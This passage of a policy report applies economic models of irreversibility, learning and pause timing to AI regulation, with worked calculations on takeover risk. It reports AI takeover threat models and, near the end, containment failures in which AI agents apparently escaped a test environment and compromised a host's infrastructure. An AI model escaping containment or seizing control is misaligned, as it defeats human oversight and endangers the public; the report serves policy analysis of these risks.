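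Radiation safety rules address lasting harm. Regulators assume that cancer risk rises in proportion to a person's total dose, so staying healthy for a year does not cancel that year's dose. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends that workers receive no more than 20 millisieverts (a unit of radiation dose) a year on average over five years, and no more than 50 in any single year, so workers can shift some exposure between years but cannot take it all at once. Employers must also keep doses as low as they reasonably can, even below these limits, so the unused part of a limit is not an entitlement.

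A country could copy this structure for leaked records by combining its ten-year cap of 10 percent with a limit of, say, 2 percent in any one year. The yearly limit would matter most if the regulator had misjudged the risk, because most of the budget would still be unused when the mistake was discovered.

Dose limits can also depend on age. NASA used to allow younger astronauts less radiation over their careers than older ones, partly because they had more years in which to develop cancer. The same reasoning applies to early leaks. NASA now sets a single career limit of 600 millisieverts for everyone, based on the risk to a 35-year-old woman. This is simpler to apply, but stricter than older astronauts' own risk would require.

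## Does the chance to learn favour waiting or deploying?

The schedules so far assume that the regulator knows how harmful deployment is, but nobody may know whether a new AI system does serious harm at all. If evidence will emerge over time without deployment, strict early rules let society wait for it before taking a step it cannot undo. But those rules delay the evidence if the harm shows only when people use the system.

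### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose a country could publish anonymised medical records for companies to train AI on, but nobody could recall the records afterwards. Publication would bring $10 million of benefits this year. If nobody can work out which patients the records describe, the later benefits are worth $150 million. If somebody can, the later harm exceeds the later benefits by $100 million. The two outcomes are equally likely, and researchers will know next year which is correct.

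Publishing now is worth 10 + 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 100, or $35 million on average. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 150, or $75 million on average, because the country will then publish only if the records turn out to be safe. It should therefore wait, even though publishing now would do more good than harm on average.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, described this effect for the development of wild land, as did Claude Henry in the same year. The *option value* of waiting is the difference between what two planners expect when both wait. The planner who will use the news expects $75 million, while the one who will decide on today's averages expects $25 million from publishing next year, so the option value is $50 million. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proves that option value is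 never negative. It is the same quantity that a firm gains by postponing a factory until it knows the price of its product.

Acting now can be better than waiting even when the option value is positive. If publication brought $60 million this year, publishing now would be worth $85 million, compared with $75 million for waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) make this point in *Quasi-Option Value*, replying to a critic who had confused the option value with the net advantage of waiting. The option value is zero if no news is coming or if nobody could act on it.

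Strict rules can have costs that nobody can recover either. The OECD points out in its discussion of cost-benefit analysis that the costs of a policy may be as irreversible as the damage it prevents. Charles Kolstad in 1996 and Robert Pindyck in 2000 developed the argument for climate policy: a country that scraps its coal plants early can't get the money back if warming turns out milder than it feared. Similarly, a ban on AI agents might make hospitals train clerks whom they will not need once the ban ends. That is a reason to wait before imposing the ban. (The benefits lost during a pause are a separate matter, and the $10 million in the example already covers them.)

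So each side has an option value, and the larger irreversible loss should weigh more. If a company can fix a fault in days, the sunk costs of a strict rule may well be the larger loss, but it is hard to imagine a rule with sunk costs comparable to the losses from an AI takeover.

### When time alone brings the news

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each of many sectors can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Let μ be the probability that a disaster will ever come, and λ the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming. In their numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent and λ is 5 percent, so a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that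 one will ever come, so μ falls to 13 percent after ten such years and 8 percent after twenty.

When a disaster strikes, some sectors can go back to the old technology at once. Others cannot go back at all, and η is the chance that a sector is stuck in this way. A sector should adopt the new technology when

gain this year > μ × λ × η × L

where L is the present value of everything the sector would lose by being stuck: the output of the old technology, plus the damage, minus the output of the new technology.

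In one example, the yearly damage in a sector would be three times the new technology's output. As in the paper, η is 50 percent and the discount rate is 4 percent. The new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, so after ten quiet years the new technology produces 6 percent more. The chance of a disaster that traps the sector is then 0.33 percent a year, and a trapped sector would lose about 202 times the old technology's yearly output. The expected loss is 66 percent of that yearly output, which exceeds the 6 percent gain, so the sector should wait. The gain and the expected loss become equal after about 35 years, at 23 percent each.

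Adoption is gradual because damage differs by sector. In the example it ranges from one to five times output, so the planner admits the least dangerous sectors first and the others as μ falls. The table was calculated for this report from the paper's formula. It shows full adoption after about 40 years with slower growth and almost 60 with faster growth, which matches the paper.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is coming | Sectors using it: growth 2.6%, η = 50% | Sectors using it: growth 3.8%, η = 50% | Sectors using it: growth 2.6%, η = 5% |
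|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% | 45% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% | 100% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% | 100% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% | 100% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% | 100% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption also speeds up for most of the period. The expected loss is proportional to μ, so each time μ halves, the planner can accept roughly twice as much potential damage, which adds more sectors than the previous halving did.

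Faster technical growth can slow adoption. It speeds adoption at first, because the new technology overtakes the old one sooner, but after about 22 years the effect reverses. Damage is proportional to the technology's abilities, so it grows faster too. Faster growth also offsets more of the discounting applied to future losses. At a 4 percent discount rate, a yearly loss that grows at 2.6 percent has a total present value of 71 times its current size, compared with 500 times if it grows at 3.8 percent. Being stuck with the technology then means centuries of losses, while waiting another year still gives up only one year's gain.

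This holds only if the damage would exceed what the new technology produces. For smaller damage, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth speeds up adoption. Their model also requires growth to stay below the discount rate, so it cannot represent a scenario like Gan's, in which the quality of AI services rises tenfold in 18 months.

The case for waiting depends heavily on η. If η is zero, the right-hand side of the condition is also zero, so every sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it is better, however bad the disaster would be. If η is 5 percent, the last sector adopts it after about 15 years instead of 43.

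The model optimistically assumes that a sector that can switch back does so at once and suffers no damage. In practice, GPT-4o's sycophancy lasted for days and Waymo's school-bus fault for weeks or months. But a short delay in switching back makes little difference. If every sector could switch back after three months of damage, the sector with threefold damage should wait a little over a year by this report's calculation, compared with 35 years when half of all sectors can never switch back.

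Companies that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too early, and Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this with a tax on use. The tax's growth rate equals the technology's growth rate minus the rate of learning, λ(1 − μ). If the technology grows 2.6 percent a year, the tax initially falls 1.4 percent a year, so the rules loosen by this measure too. If the technology improved faster than people learned, the tax would rise, even though each year without a disaster made one less likely.

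All of this assumes that people learn about the technology at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. Under this assumption, a country that bans AI agents for ten years would learn as much about them as one that puts them in every hospital. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, and they leave other kinds of learning to future work.

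### When harm shows only in use

Economists argued about this assumption long before AI. Fisher and Hanemann call learning *dependent* if development itself produces the information, and *independent* if the information comes from somewhere else. For example, an oil company has to drill off the Californian coast to find out whether there is oil, but biologists can study the medicinal uses of wild plants without anyone clearing the land. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was more common where the main doubt concerned environmental harm.

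Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, examines dependent learning for AI. (Joshua Gans is not the Gan of the pacing model.) Economic Policy's summary of the study, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disrupted education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. These harms depend on how millions of people respond to the technology, which a laboratory can't reproduce.

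The model has two periods. In the first, a regulator allows AI in a share x of its possible uses. Full use brings a benefit b per period and, if AI is harmful, damage d. The regulator initially believes that AI is harmful with probability μ. If it is, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals x, so a regulator who allows half of all uses has a 50 percent chance of finding out. The regulator multiplies the value of second-period results by β.

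Let b be 1, d be 4 and β be 0.9. Without any chance to learn, AI would be worth using as long as μ was below b/d, or 25 percent. The results below are this report's own calculations from the model's payoffs, because the printed formulas in an earlier draft, Gans (2024), contain errors. Those formulas would put the cut-off for reversible adoption at 61 percent instead of 39.

If the regulator can withdraw AI after the first period, full use is worth

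b − μd + β(1 − μ)b

The first two terms are the average result of the first period. The last is the benefit of a second period, which the regulator allows only if no harm has appeared. The sum is positive if μ is below (1 + β)b/(d + βb), or about 39 percent. At a prior of 30 percent, for example, it is worth deploying to find out whether harm appears, because the average loss of 0.2 in the first period is smaller than the average gain of 0.63 in the second.

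The trade-off changes if first-period uses are permanent. As long as the regulator would expand to full use after a quiet first period, the value is

(x + β)(b − μd) + βμ(d − b)x(1 − x)

The first part is the average result of deploying a share x now and everything later. The second part is the value of the news, where x is the chance of discovering harm and 1 − x is the share of uses from which the regulator can still keep AI out. The news has no value if the regulator allows no uses, because it then learns nothing, or if it allows all of them, because it then learns the truth too late to act on it.

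If adoption is permanent, full use is best when the prior is below 15 percent. As the prior rises further, the best share falls to about 69 percent at a prior of 20 percent and about 41 percent at a prior of just under 29 percent, then drops straight to zero. At a prior of 30 percent, the formula peaks at a share of 38 percent, but the value there is slightly negative, so the regulator should allow no use. If adoption is reversible, full use is best at priors of both 20 and 30 percent.

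Even permanent adoption can therefore be worth starting when AI looks harmful on average, but only for priors between 25 and 29 percent. The range is narrow because, in this model, a 40 percent chance of discovering the harm requires adopting AI in 40 percent of all possible uses, and those uses cannot be reversed.

*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), a commentary for a general audience, recommends more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage. The formulas above give little support to that advice, since a trial that covers 1 percent of uses has only a 1 percent chance of revealing harm. Small experiments are worth running if their chance of revealing harm is much larger than the share of uses they cover.

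### Testing on a few people first

Fisher and Hanemann (1985) asked, among other questions, how much use is needed to learn something. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) base a rule on this question. If the expected benefit of an AI system exceeds its expected harm to everyone, the regulator allows full release at once. Otherwise, the regulator allows a test on a limited number of people and then uses the result to approve general release or order withdrawal.

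The size of the test depends on how quickly information accumulates. Suppose a test on 100,000 people is certain to give an informative result, and a smaller test's chance of giving one is the square root of its size as a share of 100,000. A test on 1,000 people, 1 percent of that number, then has a 10 percent chance. The model allows exponents other than one half, but in each case the first people tested add the most to the chance.

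This example follows the form of their model but uses invented numbers. A country of one million people expects a net loss of $100 for each person in the test. An informative result would be worth an average of $10 per inhabitant, because the country could then release the system if it was good and withdraw it if it was bad. The best test has 25,000 people. It costs $2.5 million and has a 50 percent chance of an informative result, so its expected benefit is $5 million. Testing 100,000 people would cost $10 million and bring an expected benefit of $10 million, leaving the country no better off than if it had done nothing. If the test is uninformative, the system stays off the market because it still looks harmful on average.

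Guerreiro and colleagues show that making developers pay for harm and letting them decide how much to test fails if developers are more optimistic than society and the regulator cannot observe their beliefs. Optimistic developers expect to pay little, so they release too much. A tax based on their stated beliefs would give them a reason to misstate those beliefs. A direct limit on the number of users avoids the problem because the regulator doesn't need to know what developers think.

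The paper cites Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Claude Mythos, as a real case of such testing. The comparison fits only partly. Glasswing may have shown what the model could do, but its main purpose was to protect software by getting it patched, which is different from finding out whether harm exists.

The two-stage rule assumes that the regulator can reverse a release. When it can't, Guerreiro and colleagues reduce the rule to a single decision, in which the regulator allows the system if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm and forbids it otherwise. Testing then has no value in their model, because they represent irreversibility by giving the second period no weight. This conclusion seems too strong, because a test can affect its participants permanently and still inform the decision about everybody else.

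### Where the harm shows, and when

The table compares these assumptions by giving the best share of uses in the first period under Gans's payoffs, with the same benefit, damage and discounting as before. In the middle row, a trial covering 1 percent of uses is certain to reveal any harm. In the last row, laboratory work is certain to reveal it by the second period, whatever the regulator allows. The calculations are again this report's own.

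| Where harm shows | Prior 20%, reversible | Prior 20%, permanent | Prior 30%, reversible | Prior 30%, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to use | 100% | 69% | 100% | 0% |
| In a 1 percent trial | 100% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| In the laboratory | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In every row of the table, a reversible system that looks beneficial on average should go into full use. In the other cases, the best choice depends on whether harm shows up in a small trial or only in large-scale use. If adoption is permanent and the prior is 20 percent, a small trial followed by a decision is worth 0.72, compared with 0.43 for the best choice when only large-scale use is informative. If the prior is 30 percent, the technology is worth 0.62 with the trial and would not be worth starting without it.

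Waiting can be justified even if laboratory work might miss a harm. If the prior probability of harm is 20 percent and adoption is permanent, the regulator should wait when the laboratory has at least a 37 percent chance of finding a harm that exists. Below that, immediate full use is better, because waiting forgoes a period of benefits and reveals too little to make up for the loss.

Some harms are too rare for a small trial to detect reliably. If one conversation in a million leads to serious harm, a trial with 10,000 conversations has a 1 percent chance of including a single case. Reaching a 95 percent chance takes about three million conversations, which ChatGPT's users produce very quickly. A trial can also miss a common fault, as OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o missed its sycophancy. Harms to schooling or employment may not appear in a small trial, because they arise only once most people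 have changed what they do.

Wide use is a reasonable way to learn about a chatbot fault that a company can reverse in a day. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer should look for harm in tests and restricted use, because wide use would reveal it only after copies had spread. A regulator who does not know how quickly harm will appear can still limit how fast deployment expands, and some of these limits work regardless of how learning happens.

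How soon harm appears matters as much as scale. Suppose the prior probability of harm is 20 percent and a trial would reveal 90 percent of harmful systems. If the trial finds nothing, the probability falls to 2.4 percent. But if most of the harm takes years to develop and the trial would reveal only 30 percent of harmful systems, finding nothing lowers it only to 15 percent. For example, a false allergy in a medical record turns up at the patient's next appointment, while a leak of the record may go unnoticed until a blackmailer uses it. The leak is also the harm that nobody can undo, so a few months without visible problems are weak evidence where evidence is most valuable.

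An AI takeover is the extreme case, because using the systems can reveal it only by causing it. If the damage in Gans's formula is raised from 4 to 100 to include the loss of the future, the highest acceptable prior for full use falls from 39 percent to just under 2 percent. Years without a takeover are informative only if one could have happened, so if companies deploy nothing, the lack of a takeover shows very little about what the systems would do, whatever Acemoglu and Lensman's formula implies for disasters in general.

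Evidence about takeover therefore has to come from laboratory tests and from smaller failures that people can still correct. Economic Policy states that the case for a pause depends on learning during it. Strict rules without testing postpone the risk, but the regulator will know little more when they end.

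## When should the strictest rules come first?

The main argument for putting the strictest rules first is that safety knowledge gained early makes every later model safer. Strict early rules are therefore most useful if researchers use the extra time to gain that knowledge. A method for detecting deception in this year's models may also work on next year's, which will probably be more dangerous, but it can't help if researchers find it only after a takeover.

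The argument can justify strict rules while models are still fairly safe. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three of the 18 months, and the hazard in the first month is only 0.0047. A regulator who considered only the current month's risk would have little reason to act at the start, even though a pause does the most good then.

### What a month's pause is worth

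Gan considers a company that stops advancing capability for a while, continues its safety research, and then resumes the path it would otherwise have followed. For a short pause, the cumulative hazard saved per month is

v = mA − w

Here A is the hazard still ahead, and m is the rate at which a month of research reduces it. The hazard during a pause, w, consists only of the current model's state hazard.

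At the start of the scenario, A is 1.386, m is 0.086 and w is 0.002. A month's pause then reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent. This reduction is about 50 times the risk of waiting.

A later pause reduces risk less, because the current model is more dangerous to keep in use and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. From month 15.9 on, a company that pauses for a month to do safety research at its usual rate adds more risk than it removes.

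A company can learn faster during the pause if it moves computing power from capability research to safety research. In the scenario, this raises the share of computing power used for safety from 5 to 55 percent, but knowledge grows only 2.16 times as fast. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, since staff can learn by studying deployed models, and the other half has diminishing returns. Starting with a 12-month pause of this kind cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent.

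The table applies Gan's formulas to several starting dates. Most of the figures are this report's own calculations.

| Start of pause | Hazard still ahead | Monthly hazard of standing still | Hazard saved per month, usual research | Probability of catastrophe with a 12-month safety pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1.386 | 0.002 | 0.117 | 15% |
| Month 6 | 1.344 | 0.005 | 0.111 | 19% |
| Month 12 | 1.229 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 31% |
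| Month 15 | 1.048 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 50% |
| Month 17 | 0.661 | 0.183 | −0.126 | 81% |

Delaying a pause by six months loses fairly little of its benefit, because hardly any of the danger has passed by then. A 15-month delay loses more than half of the benefit, and a pause in month 17 leaves society worse off than no pause. A regulator who waits for clearer signs of danger may therefore act too late for a pause to help.

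These numbers still depend on the AI Futures Project's guesses. Gan sets m so that a 12-month pause with the usual safety effort produces the Project's figure of 40 percent, so the fall from 75 to 40 percent is an input to the model. The further fall to 15 percent depends on another assumption, about how much faster researchers learn with more computing power.

The best date does not depend on the 75 percent. If every hazard in the scenario were reduced by the same proportion, A and w would shrink together, and v would still be highest at the start and negative after month 15.9. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 10 percent, the year-long safety pause at the start would lower it to about 1.2 percent.

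### When a later pause is better

Safety research may become more productive as models improve, because researchers can study the systems that matter and use them as assistants. What researchers learn early may also lose value if later models work differently. Gan tests both possibilities for the 12-month safety pause, keeping the probability of catastrophe without a pause at 75 percent.

If research becomes three times as productive by the end, the best time to begin a pause is still at the start. If instead half of early knowledge is lost by the end, the best time is month 2.1, but waiting until then lowers the probability of catastrophe by only 0.03 percentage points. If both happen, the best time is month 9.2, and pausing then leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start.

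A regulator who does not know which assumptions are right should still lean towards an early pause. Starting at once raises the chance of catastrophe by 3 percentage points if month 9.2 would have been better. But if research stays equally productive and its results keep their value, waiting until month 9.2 raises the chance from 15 to 24 percent. By this report's calculation, waiting by mistake therefore adds about three times as much risk as starting early by mistake.

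The case for waiting is somewhat stronger if development is slower. When full-speed development takes 36 months and both assumptions hold, the best time to start the pause is month 26.1, which lowers the probability by about 6 percentage points more than pausing immediately. If research instead stays equally productive and keeps its value, pausing immediately is best in the slower scenario too.

### If safety research achieves little

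A late pause depends far more on productive safety research than an early one does. At the start of the scenario, v is positive as long as a month of research removes more than 0.17 percent of later hazard, well below the 8.3 percent that Gan assumes. The minimum rises to 1.4 percent by month 12 and 4.8 percent by month 15. These thresholds come from setting mA equal to w.

A pause at the start can lower the risk even if the research achieves nothing. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so a company that has paused for a year can resume with four times as much and pass through the dangerous levels faster. This cuts state hazard, and Gan finds that it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. The benefit disappears if the pause begins after month 12.8. It also depends on step hazard rising only in proportion to speed, because if step hazard rises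 more steeply, the rush after a pause could add risk.

When a delay starts can matter more than how long it lasts. Gan compares several rules that each delay development by up to a year. A safety pause starting at month 1.5 leaves a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if the company then resumes with all its new computing power. A constant ceiling on monthly hazard leaves a 64.5 percent chance. The ceiling does worse because it slows companies only after month 13, when their models are most dangerous to keep in use.

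Gan repeats the comparison under ten sets of assumptions about safety research and the danger that remains after development ends. The safety pause, started at its best date in each case, lowers the probability by 21 to 68 points. The ceiling's effect ranges from lowering it by 74 points to raising it by 24. The ceiling works best when safety research becomes more productive as computing power grows, because a late delay then produces much more knowledge.

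### Spending on safety without a pause

Strict early rules need not stop development. A regulator can require companies to use more of their computing power for safety research and less for customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares ways of spreading this requirement over 18 months. At full speed, a company uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. The regulator limits customers' loss to 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months of average service.

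If the company keeps the same shares throughout, it can raise safety research to 14.8 percent of computing power, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 58 percent. Using more computing power for safety research at first and less later lowers the probability to about 51 percent at the same cost to customers. The best such plan starts with more than a third of computing power in safety research and reduces that share in steps, returning to 5 percent around month 15.

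A simpler plan does almost as well. The company puts 25.8 percent of its computing power into safety until about month 12, then cuts that share to 5 percent in one step. This leaves a 52 percent chance of catastrophe. Capability research keeps its 50 percent share in both plans, so no model arrives later than it would at full speed.

Using computing power for safety research early is better partly because knowledge protects more AI models when researchers gain it sooner. It also takes less away from customers. Computing power and model quality both grow over the 18 months, so a tenth of the computing power is worth much less to customers in the first month than in the last. In the model, that tenth produces the same amount of safety knowledge at either date.

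The assumption about how much safety knowledge a tenth of the computing power produces may be wrong. If safety research needs large experiments, a tenth of a much larger supply should produce more knowledge. Gan finds that if the part of safety research that uses computing power grows with the square root of the supply, growth in the supply is no longer a reason to devote computing power to safety early. Two other reasons would still apply. Knowledge gained earlier can reduce more of the hazard still to come, and model quality makes customers' computing power more valuable over time.

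With higher productivity alone, the best plan could shift computing power from customers to safety over time only if safety research became more than about 3.2 times as productive by the end. A tripling could be enough if half of early knowledge were also lost, and that combination also favoured a later pause.

The benefit of concentrating safety research at the start depends on how much service value the regulator is willing to take from customers. With a limit of 34.5 percent, front-loading this research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 41 to 36 percent. With a limit of 69 percent, it lowers the probability only from 31 to 30 percent, because safety research already gets nearly all the computing power that capability research leaves free under a constant share. The benefit is also smaller when the estimated danger is lower. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent,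 a constant safety share reduces it to 16.3 percent and the best front-loaded plan reduces it to 13.8 percent.

### Why growth models spend more on safety later

In growth models by Chad Jones and Leopold Aschenbrenner, by contrast, society should spend a growing share of its resources on safety if extra consumption loses value fast enough as people get richer.

Gan traces the disagreement to three assumptions. One is the treatment of computing power described above. Another is that the limit on customers' losses weights a unit of service value equally at every date. Customers who already receive a great deal therefore do not become more willing to give some up, unlike the rich consumers in the growth models.

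The last difference is whether the danger ends. Gan assumes that it ends after 18 months, for instance because people still control a very capable AI that helps them make its successors safe. Safety knowledge gained in the last week can then reduce the hazard for only a week. In a growth model with no such end, knowledge gained fifty years from now can still protect many later generations. Gan finds that if some danger continues after the 18 months, the best plan shifts away from safety more slowly but still starts with more of it, provided research does not become more productive.

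The two kinds of model can both be right over different periods. A society might concentrate safety research at the start of a dangerous transition and still spend a larger share of its income on safety a century later. But if the transition has no clear end, the case for concentrating research in its early months is weaker.

### If people can repair the harm

The catastrophe in both of Gan's papers is a permanent loss of human control, but v = mA − w can also describe repairable harm. As this report's own example, suppose that hazard measures the expected number of serious hospital outages caused by AI agents, and that each outage costs $100 million. A month's pause at the start of the scenario then prevents 0.117 outages on average, avoiding $11.7 million in outage costs.

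Now suppose that backups cut the cost of every outage to $20 million, including repair. Both the harm still ahead and the harm from waiting fall by 80 percent. The best date for a pause stays the same, but the pause now saves only $2.3 million. If it costs customers $5 million in lost services, it is worth imposing only without backups. Repair that works equally well at all dates therefore doesn't change the ranking of dates, but it can remove the reason for a strict rule.

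The result is different if repair works for only some models. Early agents might make simple mistakes that staff can reverse, while later agents change so many connected systems that nobody can restore them. Or repair might improve, so that only the early harm lasts. The table shows how much harm each month of pause prevents, measured in unrepaired outages. In the last two rows, repair begins or stops working at the capability level that full-speed development reaches in month 12.

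| What people can repair | Pause at month 0 | Month 6 | Just before month 12 | Month 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.117 | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.039 |
| 80 percent of all harm | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| 80 percent of harm from earlier models only | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.102 | 0.039 |
| 80 percent of harm from later models only | 0.032 | 0.026 | 0.003 | 0.008 |

When people can repair harm from only the early models, w falls by 80 percent at the start, but A falls by only 9 percent because most of the harm comes later. Waiting while an early model is in use does little lasting harm, so a pause just before month 12 is worth almost as much as one at the start. The regulator can let people benefit from the early models for most of a year, but must act before companies reach a model whose damage nobody can repair. The value of the pause falls by more than half by month 15, so a regulator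 who doesn't know exactly when repair will stop working should act early.

When people can repair harm from the later models only, A falls by about 70 percent, but w does not change at first. A pause still does the most good at the start, but it saves much less than it would if no harm could be repaired. A pause just before month 12 saves almost nothing, because it keeps a model whose harm is permanent in use to make later models safer, when people could have repaired most of the later models' harm anyway.

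### A carbon price that starts high and falls

Climate economists have found another reason for strict early policy, which does not depend on safety research. In *Declining CO2 price paths*, Daniel, Litterman and Wagner (2019) calculate the best carbon price when nobody knows how much damage emissions will do. They find that the price should start high and then fall as uncertainty about the damage shrinks and technology makes it cheaper to cut emissions.

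The high starting price includes a kind of insurance premium. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide will do either $10 or $100 of damage, with equal chances. The average is $55. But in the bad case people will be poorer, so suppose each dollar they lose matters three times as much. Weighting the bad case by three raises the price to $77.50. Once scientists find out which case is true, the price becomes either $10 or $100, so on average it falls to $55. (The numbers are made up to show the mechanism.)

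Standard climate models can miss this effect because they use one number for both the dislike of risk and the dislike of unequal consumption at different dates. A stronger dislike of risk then also raises the discount rate, which lowers the carbon price. Daniel and colleagues separate the two attitudes and find that more risk aversion raises the price. They also estimate that delaying the policy by one year costs more than 2 percent of annual consumption, and that the cost grows roughly with the square of the delay. Their results are sensitive to several inputs. Using a later model in *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset*, Bauer, Proistosescu and Wagner (2024) likewise find that the risk of severe damage in the distant future justifies strict emission cuts soon.

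Other economists argue that the carbon price should rise over time, not fall. Olijslagers, van der Ploeg and van Wijnbergen (2020) argue in *Commit to a Credible Path of Rising CO2 Prices* that a richer economy has more to lose from warming, so each tonne of CO2 does more damage as the economy grows. Shrinking uncertainty slows the rise in their carbon price but does not reverse it. They also argue that if clean technology gets cheaper with use, governments should subsidise it directly instead of setting a temporarily high carbon price.

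In their main results, the price falls only if countries can remove enough carbon dioxide to undo almost all the warming since 1900, and even then it starts falling only around 2200. Extra emissions do more damage when the planet is already hot, so reversing the warming makes each further tonne less harmful. AI harms could work the same way if, for example, a new error in a hospital's files matters less after clerks have corrected the earlier ones.

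For AI, whether the price rises or falls depends on how much the possible damage grows before people resolve the uncertainty. In the example with the $77.50 price, the average price after the discovery is lower only if damage has grown by less than 41 percent by then. At 2 percent growth a year, damage reaches that limit in about 17 years. If the damage from an AI system doubles every year, it reaches the limit in about six months.

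A hospital can audit its files within six months, find out how many errors its AI agents make, and relax its rules if the number is low. Rules that guard against an AI takeover may need to stay strict for much longer, because months without a takeover are weak evidence that the next model is safe.

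## When should rules tighten over time?

Strict early rules work best if researchers can learn a lot from today's models. But four arguments favor saving the strictest rules for later. Later models will probably be more dangerous, researchers may learn more during a delay once they can study those models, richer societies can afford more caution, and early failures may be easier to correct. Each argument has a serious weakness, and all four assume that the regulator will tighten the rules in time.

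### Slowing down when the danger is greatest

Most of the danger in Gan's scenario comes in the last three months. The AI Futures Project also expects moving too fast to be most dangerous late in AI development, so it objects to rules that slow development mostly while models are still fairly weak. It expects this problem if companies' spending on AI research is capped at a fixed percentage of their computing power.

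Another of its options would let companies use AI for research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would have little effect while progress is slow, because a nine-month-old model is then nearly as good as a new one. It would restrict companies more once progress is fast, because the old model would be far behind. In the Project's modelling, the rule would allow faster progress than limits on computing power at low capability levels, and slower progress at high ones.

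The fact that models are growing more dangerous does not by itself mean that permitted risk should fall. As in the leaked-records example, the company may have to do less with a more dangerous model, while the country uses up its risk budget at the same rate.

A late slowdown also keeps the most dangerous models in use for longer, which is why the constant ceiling did so poorly in Gan's main scenario. Late rules therefore have to restrict using existing models as well as developing new ones. The Project also concedes that extra time at low capability helps if security is poor, since competitors can steal or copy only the weaker models during that time.

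### A pause just before deployment

The Project also expects a late delay to be more productive, because stronger models can help with safety research. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) builds a model around a similar idea. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. The patients are the people alive today, and the model counts only their interests. About 170,000 people die every day, so any delay means that more of them die before superintelligence could save them.

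Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by curing ageing. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the chance of superintelligence killing everyone was below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, that chance would have to be below 33 percent.

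Patients can also wait for a better surgeon. Let P be the chance that a launch kills everyone, k the yearly rate at which safety research reduces P, m₀ the yearly death rate today (1/40) and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). People should launch once P has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(k + m₀)

This report's formula, derived from Bostrom's assumptions, reproduces the paper's waiting times. If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, people should launch when the risk falls to 18.6 percent. That means waiting eight months if it starts at 20 percent and 9.4 years if it starts at 50 percent. If research halves the risk every year, they should wait until it falls to 3.4 percent, which takes 2.6 years from a start of 20 percent.

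A more detailed version lets the speed of safety research vary. In one scenario, developers take five years to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety research reduces the risk by 5 percent a year during that time. Once researchers can study the real system, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about four months and 25 percent for another year, and then progress slows again. By this report's calculation, research removes 48 percent of the remaining risk in those 16 months, compared with 23 percent in the five years before.

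The best pause after reaching AGI in this scenario is about nine months if the risk started at 20 percent and 16 months if it started at 50 percent. If people could also choose when to reach AGI, they should skip the first five years in both cases and then pause for 16 months. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured how much a finished system would speed up safety research.

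The short waits depend heavily on counting only people alive today, and Bostrom leaves future generations to later work. Suppose a catastrophe would also destroy future generations, and their lives are worth as much in total as a successful launch would be worth to everyone alive now. By this report's calculation, a risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year would then justify waiting about seven years in the simple model, instead of eight months.

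Bostrom's model also treats a finished system as nearly harmless until it is fully deployed. In one variant, the death rate doubles to one in 20 a year once AGI exists, which shortens the best pauses somewhat. But in month 17 of Gan's scenario, pausing carries a hazard of 0.183 a month, about 44 times the monthly death rate in that variant. Much of the disagreement between the two models arises because Gan's companies keep using their latest model during a pause, while Bostrom's developers hold the system back from full deployment.

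A late pause is therefore much safer if developers can contain what they have built, but recent failures cast doubt on whether they can. In the weeks before an August event on the subject, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI (2026). In July, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

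Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause again. Development may move to military programmes or less cooperative countries. Chips and algorithms may keep improving, so AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. A short pause may also become a permanent ban. Bostrom finds it less risky for a leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause ends when competitors catch up. But that lead is currently a few months at most.

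### What richer societies will pay

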